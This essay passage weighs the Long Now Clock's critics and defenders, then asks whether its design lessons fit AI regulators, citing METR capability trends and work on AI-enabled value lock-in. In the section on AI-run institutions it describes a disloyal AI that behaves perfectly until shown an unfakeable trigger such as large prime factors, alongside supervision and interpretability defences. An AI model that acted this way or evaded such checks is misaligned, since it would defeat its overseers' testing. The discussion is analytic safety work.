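In a 2020 essay that he quotes in his later piece, Karpf called the Clock a monument to "a profound failure of the imagination". He complains that rich technologists look thousands of years ahead while ignoring climate disruption, which is already coming and will hurt some people far more than others. He expects the easiest way into the mountain will be to know Bezos or someone on the Foundation's board. In *Eternity Now!*, Marcus makes a similar contrast by opening an essay on the Clock with Winter Storm Uri, which caused blackouts across Texas in 2021.

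Karpf was particularly angry that Hillis said in 2011 that the Clock was more important than cancer because it would make more difference to more people over the long run. Hillis had co-founded a biotech company to speed up cancer research, and an interviewer had asked how he could justify working on the Clock instead. Karpf points out that the date of a cure matters a great deal to people who have cancer now, even if it won't matter in 500 years, when everyone it saved will be dead. He thinks we owe more to people living 50 years from now than to those living 750 years from now. Karpf also argued in 2022 that AGI was nowhere near and might never exist, which is much harder to defend today.

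Hillis defends the Clock by comparing it to the pyramids. He says a picture of a pyramid makes people think about the long human past, but we have no such symbol for the future. Science fiction comes closest, but it shows particular futures, and he wants to leave people room to imagine their own. In an interview, *10,000 Years*, he says that global warming was abstract to him until he had to allow for melting ice caps in the Clock's design. For at least one technologist, then, the Clock had the opposite effect to the one Karpf describes. But in the same answer Hillis says that radioactive waste will become a valuable resource, so we should store it where people can get it out again. Many environmentalists would disagree. Hillis came to think about both problems by looking further ahead, but other people could look just as far ahead and reach different conclusions.

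Michelle Bastian has a more fundamental objection. She calls the Clock "chronowashing", by analogy with greenwashing, in which a company advertises its concern for the environment to distract people from the damage it does. Chronowashing uses concern about time in the same way. Her evidence comes from Amazon, the source of Bezos's fortune. In 2021 ITV News found one of its British warehouses destroying millions of unused items because outside sellers couldn't profitably keep storing them. She says that Amazon encourages customers to expect everything immediately and that its order pickers work at high speed on insecure contracts. She doubts that one clock in a mountain can compete with all this in shaping how people think about time.

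She also thinks the Foundation has misdiagnosed the problem. Its supporters assume that people do harm because they can't see far enough ahead, but she argues that people with power can see the harm and don't count the people it falls on. Pollution caused nine million premature deaths in 2019 alone, and the communities suffering from it have been saying so for decades. As a contrast, she describes the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott, who gave away more than $2.7 billion in June 2021 with no restrictions on how charities spent it. An organisation that knows it can pay its staff for the next five years can plan ahead. This may also be true of the Foundation, which has small reserves and no endowment.

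The Clock's defenders mostly respond to critics by discussing its cost. Rose compares its price to that of a Hollywood film and says the expense is worthwhile if it inspires even a few people to take on longer projects. He thinks feeding the world and dealing with climate change are jobs for governments, and that governments would never pay for something as odd as the Clock. Ialenti compares Bezos's $42 million with the $105 million budget of *The Smurfs 2*. Bastian answers that only someone used to billionaires could think $42 million insignificant. She calculates that an Amazon delivery driver on 2022 wages would need to work 1,346 years without a holiday to earn it, which implies a wage of about $15 an hour. Both comparisons use the Clock's early budget, so they understate its cost.

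The film comparison is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks the Clock is a waste of money. It doesn't answer Bastian's complaint about how Bezos made the money, and neither Rose nor Hillis discusses Amazon's warehouses when defending the project. But Bastian shows only that Amazon encourages haste and waste, not that the Clock makes anyone overlook this. The Clock instead gave Karpf and Marcus a reason to write about Bezos. The members Ialenti met said that the Clock is doing its job when critics start thinking about privilege and inheritance. This is a bit too convenient, because it's hard to see what would count as failure if even outrage counts as success.

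### Does the Clock change how people think?

Hillis says he often meets people who had never taken 10,000 years seriously until they heard about the Clock. He adds that the Clock has started to appear in children's books and that some people are designing long-term clocks of their own. This is weak evidence of the Clock's influence, because people who approach its inventor are likely to be interested in it already, and thinking about the distant future doesn't necessarily lead anyone to act differently.

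Forbes, in The Conversation, worries that thinking in millennia could paralyse people rather than make them responsible, because railways, pensions and even countries would stop mattering to them. He would prefer people to think in decades and centuries. Hillis believes that a longer view gives people more leverage over the future, but neither he nor Forbes offers any data.

Rose admits that it's hard to measure the Foundation's influence or know whether it has affected long-term thinking. He counts among the Foundation's biggest successes a bestselling Neal Stephenson novel that used the idea of the Clock. That is a fair standard for a project that set out to create a myth, but a novel's popularity doesn't show that its readers now plan further ahead. On Ialenti's camping trip, people who cared enough about the Foundation to spend a freezing night in the desert barely mentioned the Clock.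 When he brought it up, they shrugged and said the Foundation was about much more than that.

The results of Long Bets, a Foundation project that lets people bet on the future for charity, are easier to measure. A ten-year bet by the investor Warren Buffett sent $2.2 million to a charity, although most of the board had thought Long Bets was a horrible idea. This shows the Foundation can help people keep a commitment for a decade, which is a thousandth of the 10,000 years it wants them to think about.

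Researchers could test the Clock's influence fairly cheaply. They could tell some people about the Clock and others about an ordinary monument, then ask everyone to divide a donation between present and future needs, and ask again a few months later. This would test only the effect of hearing about the Clock, though, and Hillis designed the visit itself to stretch people's sense of time. Researchers could survey visitors once the site opens, but people willing to travel that far to wind the Clock have probably thought about the distant future already, so it would be hard to tell whether the visit had changed their thinking.

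## Does the comparison hold for institutions that would govern AI?

Hillis wrote his design rules for clocks, so any parallel between the Clock and a body that oversees AI is an inference. A regulator could copy some of the rules but would struggle to copy the Clock's main protections, because the Clock does one unchanging job in a desert, while a regulator would hold power over a fast-moving industry. Some writers on AI also think AI could make institutions last far longer than 10,000 years, and they worry that nobody could then change them.

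### What a regulator could copy

The Long Now Foundation includes "allow inspection" among its rules for the Clock. An AI regulator could follow this rule by publishing its tests, its thresholds and the reasons for its decisions.

Outsiders would also need to see inside the companies, which is harder than inspecting the Clock's gears. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had redacted material. It also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several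 plausible interpretations, so even the people who saw it were unsure what it meant.

A regulator could keep its legal powers separate from the tests it uses, just as Hillis kept the Clock's functions separate, and then replace an outdated test without a new law. METR, which rates each task by how long people take to finish it, has done something like this on a small scale. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it recently added much longer tasks to its collection without changing the unit of measurement.

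The Clock's designers also expected that it would sometimes stop and need restarting. Institutions stop too, when their funding lapses or a court suspends their powers. If the same approach suits institutions, a regulator should leave records and test materials that new staff could use to resume its work. This wouldn't be enough if Burja is right that institutions depend on knowledge nobody writes down. A regulator might therefore want a sister organisation abroad doing similar work, whose staff could train the replacements.

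The room the Clock leaves for successors to make changes is probably the feature that transfers best to an AI regulator. Bezos can add his own displays to the Clock without dismantling it. A regulator whose founders expected changes could likewise adapt without being abolished and replaced. That freedom is more dangerous in a regulator, though, because successors could use it to weaken the rules.

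### What a regulator could not copy

Hillis explains the Clock's remote location by saying, "Things mostly survive for a long time on the margins." An AI regulator can't be remote or worthless, so it faces the danger Hillis sees in becoming important. If it can delay a product worth billions of dollars, companies have good reason to lobby it, hire its staff and press politicians to appoint friendly leaders. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it should control. The regulator could avoid capture by giving up its powers, but then there would be little point in preserving it.

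Another of the Long Now Foundation's rules is to "expect non-malicious human interaction". This makes sense for a machine whose visitors have hiked all day to see it, even if the caretaker still has to watch for vandals. But a regulator has to assume that some of the people it deals with will study its procedures to get around them.

Testing is also much easier for a clock. Hillis's team could simulate 10,000 years of wear because a machine can repeat the same movement quickly. Nobody can speed up the elections, budget cuts and scandals that a regulator would have to survive. Its founders could rehearse a crisis before it opens, but the participants would know that no company's future depended on the result.

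The Clock's task stays the same, but a body that oversees AI has to keep revising what it looks for because the systems keep gaining abilities. One way to track these gains is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long tasks take human experts. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours. The model may take more or less time than the expert.

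*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that these horizons double about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. At that pace, they grow about tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two. A regulator that spent two years writing a rule would then apply it to models that could handle tasks about a hundred times longer than models could when it started. The clock prototype in London can stop for a year without harm, but a regulator that closed for a year would reopen to models with about ten times the horizon.

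The trend in METR's time horizons seems solid, although the individual measurements are less so. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift the date when models reach a given horizon by only about four months, so better measurement wouldn't give a regulator much more time.

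It is less clear how fast AI is improving at work that a computer can't grade. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Newsroom America also reports that newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, have reached "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, while models a year ago were clearly below it. Designing evaluations is a large part of an AI regulator's work, so that work may be changing more slowly than the abilities of the AI it tests. But an institution run by AI would need AI that is good at designing evaluations.

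### How AI could make an institution last

*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build institutions that pursue chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. It defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Like the Clock project, the full version (Forethought, 2023) deals with how to make something that outlives its makers and still does what they wanted, though its main text doesn't mention the Clock.

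The argument begins with the claim that writing preserves too little of an institution's values. We can read the Bible, but we can't ask its authors about technologies they never imagined. An institution with AGI could instead store whole minds that had learned its values in detail, and ask them about new cases. Computers can correct small copying errors by keeping several copies of the data and using the version most of them share. Protecting against larger accidents requires copies in different places. Suppose an institution keeps copies at six sites, each with an independent 1% chance of destruction in any year, and replaces any lost copy before the next year begins. The chance of losing all six in the same year is 0.01⁶, or one in a trillion. Over a million years, the risk is about one in a million.

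That figure holds only if the sites fail independently, and the waqfs in a conquered region did not. Finnveden and colleagues accept that copies protect only against local disasters, so their argument also requires the institution to be powerful.

AI systems would replace human staff. People die, retire and want things for themselves, and soldiers sometimes stand aside during a coup. An AI system wouldn't age, and its designers might be able to give it no goals except the institution's. How much human mortality matters is uncertain. Forethought cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. It also cites Anders Sandberg's analysis, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. If Sandberg is right, most of the gain from using AI staff would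 have to come from their loyalty rather than their long life.

The AI staff's values might still change, because the staff would have to keep learning about the world. Finnveden and colleagues suggest regularly resetting systems to an earlier, well-tested state and having systems that have learned less supervise those that have learned more. For an important decision, they suggest starting many copies of the original system, giving each a different summary of the evidence, and letting them vote. If each of three systems has an independent 1% chance of making a random error, the chance that at least two are wrong is about 0.03%.

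An institution staffed by AI systems could do some of the testing that human institutions can't, by putting copies of its staff through thousands of simulated crises. But a disloyal system could wait for a signal that its testers can't fake. Forethought's example is the prime factors of a very large number, which are easy to check but extremely hard to find. A system could behave perfectly until someone showed it the factors. Forethought suggests supervising a system whenever it meets such an input, and using tools that read its internal computations.

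The last step deals with enemies. Finnveden and colleagues suppose that the institution has uncontested military and economic power and wants to keep it. It could then stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution. Forethought considers an extreme version in which a separate AI system watches each person. It estimates that renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching one person all year would have cost about $88,000, but Forethought expects the price to fall and thinks far less surveillance would probably be enough.

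These conditions are hard to meet. People would have to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their designers intend. An easier version of the problem would do, because human-level systems would be enough and a dominant institution could use slow, expensive methods. Most of the world's military and economic powers would also have to set up the institution, or one group would have to become dominant. Finnveden and colleagues argue mainly that such an institution is feasible, and say little about how likely it is. They call the parts of their argument about storage and dominance solid, but are less sure that an institution could identify every source of drift.

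### Objections and later work

The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, disputes the assumption of dominance. He was responding to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, but his objection also applies here. He argues that values could become permanent only if one power kept its own values stable and then imposed them everywhere. He thinks the only scenario that comes close is "foom", in which one AI system improves itself so fast that it overtakes everyone else, and he doubts this will happen. He adds that even a dominant power on Earth would face competition from aliens in about a billion years.

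The point about aliens does little to help anyone living in the next million years. The doubt about foom is more serious. It looks somewhat weaker now that METR has found evidence that AI may have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, but a doubling at one company is still far from a system that leaves every rival behind.

Wei Dai made a different objection in the comments on Finnveden and colleagues' summary. He imagines a civilisation that has permanently committed itself to maximising pleasure. One of its AI systems finds a convincing argument that a new design would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but AI systems throughout the civilisation share the reasoning flaw that makes it convincing, so they adopt the design and end up maximising something else. Voting wouldn't help, because systems with the same flaw would make the same mistake.

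Finnveden broadly agreed. He replied that a civilisation could repeat its reasoning under different conditions and ask many people and AI systems to review each argument. This should catch some errors, but only if the reviewers don't all have the same flaw. In METR's November tests, models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, the skill they would need to spot this kind of mistake.

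MacAskill takes the argument further in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He describes a dominant power that trains an AGI to enforce a constitution, stores copies of it in several places, and reloads the original to check whether later systems have drifted. He compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means. He also partly answers Hanson's objection, since he thinks single countries could do the same at home and two countries could use AGI to enforce a treaty. Unlike Finnveden and colleagues, he argues that such lasting effects are reasonably likely to begin within our lifetimes.

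He also thinks a regime wouldn't need to be permanent from the start. It might secure itself for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, then another forty, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Ten such terms would total 10,230 years, slightly more than the Clock's intended span. A regime with a 90% chance of getting through each term would have about a 35% chance of completing all ten. That is much better than an ordinary institution's odds over the same period, but it assumes the regime keeps finding ways to double how long it can secure itself.

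Companies couldn't bribe or hire away an AI regulator's staff if the staff were AIs with no interests of their own. But anyone who captured the regulator while its founders were choosing its goals might control it permanently. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) similarly argues that regimes could ensure the permanent loyalty of AI supporters much more easily than that of human ones.

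Two papers describe how values could become fixed without anyone seizing power. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model how a population's norms change when people use AI often, and warn of lock-in when developers align AI to fixed values. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that values built into governing systems today would stay in place even as moral understanding improved. It also predicts that human institutions will lose the ability to plan ahead, partly because experts who can forecast large risks will leave agencies that keep interrupting them with the latest emergency. Governments could then have rigid AI systems and few people able to see what needs changing.

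### When lasting conflicts with correcting mistakes

The Clock's keepers can alter it, stop it or scrap it. An AI-run institution might not allow such changes, because the methods that protect its values from corruption could also prevent useful revisions. Forethought notes that resets and supervision could block changes that come from reflection and learning. One of its suggested warning signs is an AI system whose thoughts show doubt about the institution's original principles, but that doubt could result from either a malfunction or a real mistake by the founders.

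Finnveden and colleagues list a ban on weapons of mass destruction among the goals that an AI-run institution could enforce. They say the institution wouldn't have to handle every borderline case as its creators would, as long as it stopped flagrant violations and interfered with very few normal activities. But what counts as a normal activity could change a great deal over a thousand years, so a permanent ban that interfered with little at first might interfere with much more later.

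Suppose governments ban all engineered viruses that can spread between people, and give AI systems the power to enforce the ban for ever. Two centuries later, researchers design a harmless virus that would spread between people and immunise them against a deadly natural disease, but the ban covers it. If people can amend the ban, they can make an exception and save many lives. But a government that wanted a weapon could ask for the same exception and describe its virus in the same way.

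Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 0.1% chance each year that someone abuses the amendment procedure to lift the ban. The ban then has only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years without such abuse. Removing the procedure removes that risk, but if there was a 10% chance that the founders drafted the ban badly, there is now a 10% chance of a mistake that nobody can ever fix. It may be worth accepting a clumsy ban forever if a single use of the weapon could kill everyone, but probably not if it would kill thousands.

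The founders could compromise, for example by requiring three votes held ten years apart. Someone who seized control of one vote would then have to keep control for another twenty years. But the researchers with the immunising virus would also have to wait twenty years while the disease kept killing people. The founders could allow faster amendments in emergencies, but then anyone who wanted a weapon would have a reason to declare an emergency.

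Japan is a partial precedent. Forethought reports that the country almost completely suppressed guns while it was fairly isolated, and that its government wanted them again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A permanent ban would have left Japan without modern weapons against the fleet. Supporters of a permanent ban would therefore want it to cover the whole world, since one armed outsider can be enough to end it. But a worldwide ban would also leave nobody outside it who could show that it had become a mistake.

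Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the best institutions might resist every kind of change except a few that their founders endorse, such as changes made through democratic votes or moral reflection. This is closer to the Clock, whose makers fixed its purpose and left much of the rest to its keepers. Such an arrangement works only if the votes stay genuine. MacAskill points out that after AGI, rulers may be able to choose the preferences of the beings they create, so a population could sincerely vote for whatever its designers wanted. Someone would then have to decide which votes counted. If AI systems decided, they could overrule the voters. If people decided, whoever controlled them could lift the ban on other changes.
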